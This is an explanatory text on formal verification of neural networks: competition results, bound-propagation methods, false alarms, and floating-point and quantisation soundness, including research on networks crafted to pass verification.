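Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own tools on problems they chose themselves. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), an annual event since 2020, runs many tools on the same problems. One of the 13 tools in 2026 was SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen, a co-organiser, wrote as a deliberately minimal baseline. It handles each problem in up to four steps:

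1. It searches for a violation with projected gradient descent, the attack described in the section on image classifiers.
2. If the search finds nothing, it runs a forward analysis called CROWN and does the inclusion check.
3. If the check fails, it runs a more precise version, α-CROWN, and checks again.
4. If this check also fails, it answers "unknown".

SuperSimple never splits a problem into cases, so its proofs come from forward analysis alone. It placed ninth. Stronger tools attempted the same problems, and if one of them proved a property on which SuperSimple had raised an alarm, the alarm was false.

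### CROWN and α-CROWN

CROWN (2018) works much like DeepPoly and uses the same upper line for an unstable ReLU. Its lower line is αx, where x is the ReLU's input. DeepPoly uses only 0 or 1 for the slope α.

Every slope α from 0 to 1 gives a sound lower bound, though. If x is positive, the ReLU outputs x, which is at least αx because α is at most 1. If x is negative, the ReLU outputs 0, which is at least αx because α is at least 0. Slopes outside this range fail. With α = 1.2, the line is at 1.2 when x = 1, above the true output of 1. With α = −0.1, it is at 0.1 when x = −1, above the true output of 0.

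The best slope depends on the rest of the network. Let x lie in [−1, 1], let the safe set be y > 0, and let the network compute

y = ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(x + 1) + 0.7.

The second ReLU is stable because x + 1 is never negative, so y = ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.2. Its true minimum is 0.2, at x = 0. Replacing the first ReLU by its lower line gives

y ≥ (α − 0.5)x + 0.2,

and the smallest value of the right-hand side is 0.2 − |α − 0.5|. With a slope of 0 or 1, this is −0.3, and the analyser raises a false alarm. With a slope of 0.5, it is 0.2, which is exact.

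α-CROWN looks for good slopes by gradient steps. Suppose it starts at α = 1 in this example. Lowering α by 0.1 raises the bound by 0.1, so after four such steps α is 0.6 and the bound is 0.1, which proves the property. The analyser can stop after any step, because every bound along the way is sound. In a larger network, α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of all the unstable ReLUs together, including those that it uses to bound hidden neurons.

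Some false alarms remain whatever slopes the analysis uses. One example is the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.5 from the earlier sections, with x in [−1, 1]. The lower line for the first ReLU is αx and the upper line for the second is 0.5x + 0.5, so the output is at least (α − 0.5)x. The best slope is again 0.5, which gives a lower bound of 0. The safe set is y > 0, so the check still fails, although the real output is always 0.5.

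### The rules of the competition

A competition problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The regular track in 2026 had 3,373 problems in 24 groups, called benchmarks, which the participants selected by vote. Time limits ranged from 20 seconds for small sentence classifiers to an average of 20 minutes for an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Each team could choose one of several rented computers of equal cost. The eight tools that finished ahead of SuperSimple ran on computers with graphics processors, while SuperSimple ran on one with 64 processor cores and no graphics processor.

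A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid violation, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for an answer of "unknown", a timeout or a crash, so guessing raises its expected score only if the guess is right more than 15 times out of 16. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and add up the 24 scores.

The penalty for wrong answers can outweigh many correct ones. On the safeNLP benchmark, the tool NeuralSAT settled 963 problems correctly but got 86 wrong, so it scored 0. SuperSimple settled 823 with no wrong answers and scored 76.2.

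For most problems, nobody knows the right answer in advance. When two tools give different answers, the one that reports a violation is judged correct if the input it gives violates the property. The next section explains how the organisers check this.

### What SuperSimple settled

The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines α-CROWN with branch and bound. The table uses the results Ladner and colleagues published for six contrasting benchmarks. "Undecided" includes timeouts and crashes as well as answers of "unknown".

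| Benchmark | Problems | SuperSimple: proved | violated | undecided | α,β-CROWN: proved | violated | undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare (malware) | 150 | 120 | 29 | 1 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| CORA (small images) | 180 | 21 | 126 | 33 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 1,080 | 161 | 662 | 257 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 186 | 54 | 38 | 94 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| ReluSplitter (altered networks) | 120 | 28 | 24 | 68 | 96 | 24 | 0 |
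| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 200 | 0 | 33 | 167 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

Across the regular track, SuperSimple correctly settled 1,551 problems (46%), while α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 (94%). The attack settled 1,007 of SuperSimple's problems, and forward analysis settled only 544. More than half of the 1,551 were on a single benchmark, safeNLP.

The share of true properties that SuperSimple can prove varies widely. It proved 120 of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN proved on MalBeWare, and 21 of 25 on CORA, which uses small images and short time limits. It proved 39% on ACAS Xu and safeNLP, and none on CIFAR-100.

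SuperSimple's results on the ACAS Xu networks, described in the aircraft section, depend strongly on the input specification. Property 1, which has a large input set, holds on all 45 networks, but SuperSimple proved it on none of them. It proved property 3 on 25 of the 42 networks where it holds, and property 4 on 29 of 42. Of these 54 proofs, 14 took about 6.5 seconds and the other 40 took between 9.5 and 9.9 seconds. If the two groups correspond to the two stages of the analysis, CROWN alone produced 14 proofs and α-CROWN, which tunes the slopes, added 40.

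SafeNLP has two networks that classify sentences, one for recognising questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and one for recognising medical queries. The designers generated variants of each sentence by changing characters and words and by paraphrasing it with a language model. A separate model turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers. The smallest box containing these lists became the input specification, and the classifier must assign the same class to every point in it. Most points in the box need not correspond to any sentence, so the 662 violations, though real, don't show that any actual sentence is misclassified.

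### How many of its alarms were false

To count false alarms, we have to separate failed inclusion checks from timeouts and crashes. The published results don't separate them for each problem, but on two benchmarks we can tell them apart fairly well using the running times and network sizes.

On ACAS Xu, SuperSimple finished every proof in less than ten seconds, well within the 116-second time limit. All the networks have the same size, so the 94 undecided problems very probably failed the check rather than ran out of time. α,β-CROWN proved 85 of these properties and found violations of the other nine, so about 90% of the failed checks were false alarms.

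The safeNLP networks are smaller, with a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, so their 20-second limit was probably long enough too. SuperSimple left 257 problems undecided, and α,β-CROWN proved the property in all of them. Across the two benchmarks, 342 of 351 alarms (97%) were false.

The share is this high because SuperSimple searches for violations first. Without the search, it would also have raised an alarm on every problem with a violation. It would then have raised 919 alarms on safeNLP, 28% of them false, and 132 on ACAS Xu, 64% of them false, though the analysis would be just as precise. A false-alarm rate therefore means little unless you know what happened before the analysis and how many of the properties are true.

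The rate also depends on how easy the violations are to find. The *SoundnessBench* (2024) benchmark contains violations that its designers hid from gradient attacks. SuperSimple found none of them, and at least 45 of the 49 problems it left undecided have a violation.

Across a broader set of 15 benchmarks, on which SuperSimple settled at least one problem and gave no wrong answers, it left 1,229 of 2,715 problems undecided. α,β-CROWN proved the property in at least 1,044 of these, or 85%, and found a violation in at least 64. Up to 121 remain open. SuperSimple may have timed out on some of the 1,044, especially on large image classifiers without a graphics processor, so the 85% is not purely a false-alarm rate.

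The analysis can also run out of memory, because the usual implementations of CROWN and α-CROWN keep all the weights and the linear bounds' coefficients on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) roughly halved peak memory by splitting this data between two GPUs, but the bounds became looser.

The count leaves out eight benchmarks, with 558 problems, for which the results list no answers from SuperSimple. Failed inclusion checks probably don't explain all eight cases. In one benchmark, on the remaining life of aircraft parts, seven other tools settled all 62 problems, and several found each of the 17 violations in less than a second. SuperSimple's attack should have found at least some of these violations, so the tool probably could not process that benchmark's networks or property files.

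It also leaves out SAT ReLU, a benchmark that turns 3-SAT formulas into networks, much as in the NP-completeness proof in the first section. SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers there, its only ones in the competition. The published totals don't show whether they were false proofs or invalid violations. A violation in this benchmark requires one output to be 0 or less, but that output becomes positive as soon as any input is not exactly 0 or 1, so a gradient search can easily miss such a point by a tiny amount.

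### When no tool knows the answer

Counting a false alarm requires a correct proof from another tool, and it can be uncertain whether a reported proof is correct. On the ViT benchmark of 200 problems with small vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, while α,β-CROWN reported 123 and no other tool reported more than 111.

The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find a violation. A tool that reports a false proof for one of the remaining images loses points only if a competitor finds a violation that the designers' own attack missed. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its 77 additional proofs are weak evidence that the properties hold. SoundnessBench describes this as a general problem. For hard cases where no tool has a proof and no attack succeeds, existing benchmarks usually have no known right answer to check a new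 claim against.

### The choice of benchmarks

SuperSimple proved nothing on CIFAR-100 partly because of how the α,β-CROWN team built that benchmark. The team removed every image on which CROWN alone could prove robustness, so SuperSimple's second step was bound to fail and only α-CROWN could have proved anything. The team filtered TinyImageNet, another benchmark of photographs, in a similar way, and SuperSimple proved nothing there either. Both benchmarks leave out the easy photographs, so these results don't mean that forward analysis fails on all photographs from the original collections.

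ReluSplitter makes problems harder without changing what the network computes. It takes problems from earlier competitions and replaces some stable ReLUs with unstable ones. For instance, a neuron x that always lies between 1 and 2 is equal to

1.5 + ReLU(x − 1.5) − ReLU(1.5 − x),

and both of these ReLUs are unstable. The new network has the same outputs, so the property stays true or false as before, but the analysis has more approximations to make. All 68 problems that SuperSimple left undecided on this benchmark have true properties. The benchmark includes the original problems as well as the altered ones.

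A benchmark can also be designed to be hard for the winner. Kaulen selected 60 problems from six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP, a method covered in the section on training. The ten problems for each classifier included three that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, and SuperSimple settled 11, all of them violations.

At the other extreme, seven tools each settled at least 97% of MalBeWare's problems, so the benchmark hardly distinguishes between them. SuperSimple is meant to identify such benchmarks and to show what a user without special expertise or hardware can expect.

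Tuning gives the stronger tools a further advantage. Teams set their own parameters, and some choose a different method for each benchmark. The NNV team, whose tool uses star sets, says it does this, while the NeuralSAT team reports that its tool needs no tuning. The gap between SuperSimple and the winner therefore reflects hardware and tuning as well as branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues suggest less tuning in future competitions.

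Rankings from different years are hard to compare. In 2025, α,β-CROWN also came first, PyRAT third and CORA fourth (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). CORA came sixth in 2026, but the number of tools had risen from seven to 13 and the number of regular benchmarks from 16 to 24, so the lower rank doesn't mean that it got worse.

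### Forward analysis inside the leading tools

The tools that beat SuperSimple mostly use forward analysis too, but they continue after an alarm. Branch and bound splits the problem into cases and runs the analysis again on each one, so the analysis's speed matters as much as its precision. Earlier tools often solved a linear program for each case. *Fast and Complete* proposed using bound propagation instead, because graphics processors can run it efficiently on many cases at once.

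α,β-CROWN takes this approach. The β refers to its treatment of the sign conditions that define a case. For example, let x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], and let a ReLU have the input z = x₁ + x₂. In the case z ≥ 0, suppose the safety margin is x₁ + x₂ + 0.5. The box alone gives a lower bound of −1.5, because the analysis doesn't use the condition on z.

The tool now subtracts βz from the margin, where β ≥ 0. Since z ≥ 0 in this case, the new expression is never larger than the margin, so a lower bound on it is also a lower bound on the margin. With β = 1, the new expression is exactly 0.5, which proves the case. The tool tunes β by gradient steps, as it does the slopes.

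For small networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass its bounds to an exact solver. In 2025, its team added a method that discards parts of a case it has already shown to be safe. The team reports that this shortened some proofs about control systems by more than half. The tool won in 2025 and 2026, after four consecutive wins reported in Illinois ECE's article *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*.

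PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, uses several kinds of zonotopes and came third in 2026. It splits the input set on small problems and splits on the signs of ReLU inputs on larger ReLU networks. It settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, as α,β-CROWN did. On CIFAR-100, it proved 88 properties, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN. It gave no wrong answers on any benchmark.

CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, also propagates zonotopes and came sixth. It splits inputs and neurons at the same time. It works backwards from the unsafe outputs, as in the aircraft section, to repeatedly narrow the set of inputs that could still cause a violation. It settled 184 of the 186 ACAS Xu problems.

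CORA placed lower than PyRAT largely because it has results on only 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks, and a missing benchmark scores 0. PyRAT finished 758 points ahead overall, but only about 152 points ahead on those 13.

### A verifier written with an AI coding agent

Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe at Stony Brook University created vibecheck, the second-place tool, in two months. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly with the model Claude Opus 4.8. The tool combines methods from the earlier sections, including zonotopes, star sets, tuned slopes and branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and scored 2,278.6 points, compared with 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN.

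The organisers recorded no wrong answers from vibecheck and one from α,β-CROWN, on SoundnessBench. α,β-CROWN settled 59 of that benchmark's 60 problems and vibecheck settled 53, but vibecheck won the benchmark because of the penalty for wrong answers.

This record is good evidence that the violations vibecheck reported are real, because the organisers ran the network on each one. It is weaker evidence that the 1,947 proofs are correct, because a coding error that made some bounds slightly too tight could produce false proofs, and these would go unnoticed unless another tool found a violation. The strongest evidence comes from SAT ReLU, where the right answers are known in advance and vibecheck got all 100 right, including the 50 with violations.

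The same caution applies to hand-written tools, since NeuralSAT and others have given wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require every tool to output proofs that a separate program can check. Users would then have to trust only that program, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

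## When a proved network runs on real hardware

The inclusion check can succeed and the analyser can report a proof even though the running system can still leave the safe set. This error can be dangerous, whereas a false alarm wastes effort. One cause is rounding, because the soundness proof in the first section assumes that the network calculates with real numbers, but computers round them. The other is a programming mistake in the analyser, which can make a computed shape too small.

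Urban and Miné accept tools that are sound only for an idealised program using real numbers, provided the makers state this clearly. For aircraft software, they conclude that soundness must cover floating-point calculations.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits: 53 in double precision (64 bits) and 24 in single precision (32 bits). If a result needs more digits, the computer rounds it. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show the consequences with a sum of three numbers. Just above 2⁵³, neighbouring double-precision numbers are 2 apart, so the format has no number 2⁵³ + 1. A computer that rounds downward therefore gets

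2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0,

because the first addition gives 2⁵³ again. If it adds the same numbers in the order 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, it gets the correct result, 1. Precision matters in the same way: 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

A neuron may add hundreds of products. The order of the additions depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the computer handles together. With parallel processing, the order can also change from one run to the next.

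### What outward rounding guarantees

The analyser also runs on a computer, so rounding can make its bounds wrong too. The standard remedy is outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the interval always contains the exact real-number result.

An analyser's output interval may not contain the result of a machine that adds in a different order. Suppose a network's output is the sum of 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ in double precision, and the safe set is y > 0. An analyser that computes 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 never has to round, so it gets the interval [1, 1] and reports a proof, which is correct for real numbers. A machine that starts with 2⁵³ + 1 rounds it to 2⁵³, so it outputs 0 and violates the property. An analyser using that order would have computed [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2] after the first addition and [0, 2] at the end. This interval contains both results, and the analyser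 would have raised an alarm because 0 is outside the safe set.

Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic with outward rounding contains the machine's result if the machine always adds in one known order and the analyser uses the same order and number format. They also prove that if the machine may add in any order, then for some inputs and some choices of the analyser's order, the interval misses a result that the machine can produce. The analyser could protect its lower bound by using the order that gives the smallest result, but sorting the numbers from largest to smallest, by value or by absolute value, doesn't always produce that order. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding that order is NP-hard.

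More precise domains don't help, because the problem already appears when a neuron adds fixed numbers. In that case DeepPoly and CROWN do the same calculation as interval arithmetic. DeepZ widens its intervals to allow for rounding, but the same negative result holds for it.

Someone who controls the weights can exploit this gap by building a network that passes verification but misbehaves only on certain machines. Szász and colleagues used such networks to test eight verifiers on 100 MNIST images each: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. All eight gave false proofs when the network could run at a different precision from the one the verifier assumed. Three other tests varied the order of addition. All eight verifiers passed the easiest and failed the hardest. DeepPoly, DeepZ and the two tools built on them, RefinePoly and RefineZono, also passed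 the middle test, which Szász and colleagues attributed to luck.

### The effect on ordinary networks

Deliberately manipulated networks don't show how often rounding invalidates a proof in normal use. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) had already found false proofs from two verifiers by looking for inputs almost exactly at the edge of the proved region, where a tiny error is enough to make the proof false.

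*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested a certifier that has a formal proof of correctness and calculates with exact fractions, so neither its own rounding nor an ordinary programming mistake could explain a false result. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the margin between two classes can change, instead of propagating a shape. If the margin at an input is greater than L·ε, the network assigns the same class to every input within distance ε.

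For three networks running in single precision, Murray found false proofs, but only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. In half precision (16 bits), the distances rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009. At the distances normally used for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, attacks on every test image that had a proof found no violations. Attacks can miss violations, but the result suggests that rounding rarely matters for normally trained networks in single precision. The certifier cannot confirm this for a particular network because it does not account for rounding.

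The same applies to most tools from the competition in the previous section. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV as assuming real arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations. PyRAT rounds outward in its own calculations.

### Proofs that cover the rounding

If the deployed system always performs the same operations in the same order, the analyser can follow that order exactly. Szász and colleagues expect practical verifiers to need strong assumptions of this kind. The analyser must then account for every relevant detail of the hardware and the software library, and an update to either can invalidate the proof. The avionics industry already controls such details for ordinary programs. According to Urban and Miné, it uses the analyser Fluctuat to assess floating-point accuracy and the compiler CompCert, which is proved to preserve the behaviour of the source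 code.

Another way to follow the exact operations is to write the network as a C program and give it to a verifier for ordinary software. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tried this on 912 problems. Without added models of the mathematical library functions, the verifier ESBMC settled 162 problems correctly and ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC settled 371 correctly but gave 121 wrong answers. The largest network had only about 170,000 parameters.

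Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the dependence on order by storing every number as a whole multiple of a fixed unit, such as 1/256. Adding these multiples is exact in any order as long as the total stays within the format's range, so only the multiplications need rounding. With rounding to the nearest unit, each product is off by at most 1/512, and a sum of 100 products by at most 100/512, or about 0.2. Szász and colleagues point out that such a limit makes sound verification of the deployed network possible. The drawbacks are a limited range and coarser values.

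A third approach keeps floating-point arithmetic and adds an error term to the proof. For a sum of n numbers with rounding to the nearest value, the error is at most about

(n − 1)·u·(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

where u is 2⁻⁵³ in double precision. This holds for every order of addition. For the sum of 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³, the limit is about 4, so the analyser would report roughly [−3, 5] and raise an alarm whichever order it used itself.

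Murray applies an error term to the whole network. D limits how far rounding can move the margin at any input within ε of the original. The real margin at the original input may be up to D smaller than the computed one. Moving to another input can lower the real margin by up to L·ε, and rounding there can make the computed margin up to D lower still. In simplified form, the proof therefore requires a computed margin greater than L·ε + 2D at the original input. With a margin of 0.5, L = 1.2 and ε = 0.3, the proof succeeds if D is below 0.07.

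The table shows the share of test images that each method both classified correctly and proved robust, first assuming real arithmetic and then allowing for single-precision rounding. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits. Murray tightened D by measuring the rounding in a double-precision run before deployment. The DeepPoly figures come from GPUPoly, its version for graphics processors, and are lenient because Murray's modified version undercounts the rounding.

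| Images | Murray, real | Murray, single precision | DeepPoly, real | DeepPoly, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| EMNIST, by class | 75.37% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
| EMNIST, balanced | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |

The two methods use different input sets, so only the two columns for the same method are comparable. DeepPoly loses more proofs because it allows for rounding at every multiplication, and these allowances grow through the layers. Murray adds only one term to the final margin. In double precision, neither method lost any proofs.

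Murray counts DeepZ and DeepPoly among the verifiers that are sound for floating-point networks. The results of Szász and colleagues show that this cannot hold for every order of addition. Murray's theory assumes standard rounding and leaves out fused operations and special hardware routines. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory, but the certifier that produced the table is a separate Python program with no machine-checked proof.

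### Networks with coarser numbers

Small devices often run quantised networks, which use integers with only a few bits to save memory and time. With 6 bits, for example, a hidden value may be a multiple of 1/16 between 0 and 3.94. The network rounds each value to the nearest multiple and clamps it, replacing any value outside the range with the nearest end. These errors are far larger than those of single precision, so a proof for the original network guarantees little about the quantised one unless something limits the difference between the two.

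*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, November 2026) uses zonotopes to calculate limits on the quantisation error. It propagates one zonotope through the original network and another through the quantised one, then subtracts one output from the other. If the resulting error is always smaller than the proved safety margin, the quantised network is also safe.

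Their main contribution is a single abstract transformer for rounding and clamping together. Suppose a neuron's input x, measured in units of the integer format, lies in [−2, 4], and the upper clamp is far away. Rounding alone gives x ± 0.5. Treating the clamp at 0 as a separate ReLU then adds a second noise term, and for any given x the output can vary by 2.25. The joint rule needs only one noise term:

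y = 0.727x + 0.545 + 0.909e_new.

For a given x, y now varies by only 1.82. Debbas and colleagues prove that no narrower strip between two parallel lines contains all the outputs.

The experiments cover ten ACAS Xu networks with 6, 8 and 10 bits and five sizes of input set, for a total of 150 cases. A second version, the constrained zonotope, adds linear constraints on the noise terms, much as a star set does, and solves linear programs for the final bounds. The baseline is the symbolic method of QEBVerif, an earlier tool that tracks the difference between the two networks. The table gives the average width of the error interval, in units of the network's scores.

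| Input change | Plain zonotope | Constrained zonotope | QEBVerif, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 0.023 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 0.051 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 0.074 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 0.102 | 1108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

Plain zonotopes took about 2 milliseconds on average, constrained ones 0.38 seconds and the symbolic method 0.56 seconds. Constrained zonotopes gave the narrowest intervals for the two smallest input sets, and the symbolic method for the rest. Which method gave the narrower interval also depended on the number of bits. At 0.023 with 6 bits, the constrained zonotope's interval was 5.1 wide, compared with 34.3 for the symbolic method. With 10 bits, the symbolic method's interval was slightly narrower, at 2.8 compared with 3.7.

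Much of the width for large input sets comes from the analysis. At 0.074, going from 6 to 10 bits changed the zonotope intervals by less than 0.3%, although the rounding became much finer. Subtracting two separately computed zonotopes loses most of the relation between the networks, as boxes do with ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). Giving both networks the same noise terms for the input hardly changed the average, which suggests the analysis loses the relation mainly at the activation functions.

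### Networks that test the analyser

A bug in verification software can produce a false proof even when the network runs exactly as the theory assumes. The tools Marabou, in 2023, and ACT, in 2026, each reported proofs for the entire vision transformer benchmark. Marabou's proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

*SoundnessBench* exposes such mistakes with networks in which its designers planted violations, so a tool that reports a proof for any of these cases is wrong. For each network, they drew 20 random inputs and chose a point near each of ten of them. They trained the network to misclassify these ten points by only a small margin, because clear errors would be easier to find, and to resist attacks everywhere else. Training against a new attack often undid the resistance to earlier ones, so each training step also included attacks from up to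 300 recent rounds. Finally, they attacked the finished networks with up to 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each and kept only the planted violations that no attack found, which left 206 violations in 26 small networks.

The first tests found mistakes in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou, but none in PyRAT. When splitting on the signs of ReLUs, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave the same ten false proofs, all on networks with average pooling, which replaces each small patch of an image by its average. Both tools use the library auto_LiRPA, whose code for average pooling was correct only when the distance between neighbouring patches equalled the width of a patch. The library's developers have since corrected this error. Agreement between two tools is weak evidence that a proof is correct if they share the code that computes the bounds.

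Kaulen and colleagues report that every SoundnessBench problem in the 2025 competition had a violation, so a tool could avoid false proofs by never reporting a proof. The 2026 version mixed true and false properties. Ladner and colleagues report the following results for its 60 problems.

| Tool | Proved | Violations found | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
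| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

The organisers also penalise a tool for claiming a violation without a valid input to support it, so the nine penalties may not all be for false proofs. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark, which may have helped its tool find more violations than any other tool. NeuralSAT got all 100 answers right on SAT ReLU, the other benchmark with known answers, so a tool that makes no mistakes on one set of networks can still make them on another.

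### Checking the bounds and the rules

Testing only an analyser's final answer misses many mistakes, because the property may still be true when a computed bound is slightly too tight. ACT therefore runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that the intermediate values lie within the computed bounds. In the first section's worked example, the neuron x21 takes values from 1 to 2. If a mistake made the analyser report [1.2, 2], running the network with both inputs at 0 would give x21 = 1 and expose the error at that neuron. However, a sample can miss the inputs that would expose an error.

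When a verifier gives a wrong answer, developers have to find the cause, which is difficult in a large network. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) starts with two verifiers that disagree and determines which is wrong in the same way as the competition. It then shrinks the network for as long as the wrong answer persists, leaving developers a much smaller example to examine.

*ConstraintFlow* (2024) presents a language in which developers write abstract transformers and a program automatically checks whether they are sound for all inputs. The paper tests the checker on existing transformers with random changes, such as a plus replaced with a minus or a lower bound with an upper one. The checker detected unsound rules for every type of operation tested, usually in less than a second for simpler operations. A rule that passes the check is sound, but a separate program that implements the rule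 can still contain mistakes.

### Violations at the edge of the safe set

Rounding also makes it harder to decide which of two disagreeing tools is wrong. Earlier competitions accepted a violation that met the conditions within a small tolerance. Suppose a network computes y = 1.00005 − x for x in [0, 1], and the safe set is y > 0. The property is true because y is never less than 0.00005. But if the organisers allowed x to exceed its limit by 0.0001, a tool could submit x = 1.0001, where y is −0.00005. One tool could then correctly prove the property while another received credit for a violation.

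Since 2026 the input has to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime and ignore any output that the tool reported. If the output they compute is a violation without any tolerance, the result counts fully and can overturn another tool's proof. If the output misses being a violation by at most 0.0001, they put the result in a separate class, where the tool gets full points but they can't use its result to penalise a tool that reported a proof.

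The reference run uses floating-point arithmetic too. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that an input extremely close to the edge may count as a violation on one system and not on another. The rule therefore makes the competition's verdict reproducible, but the verdict can still depend on the machine.
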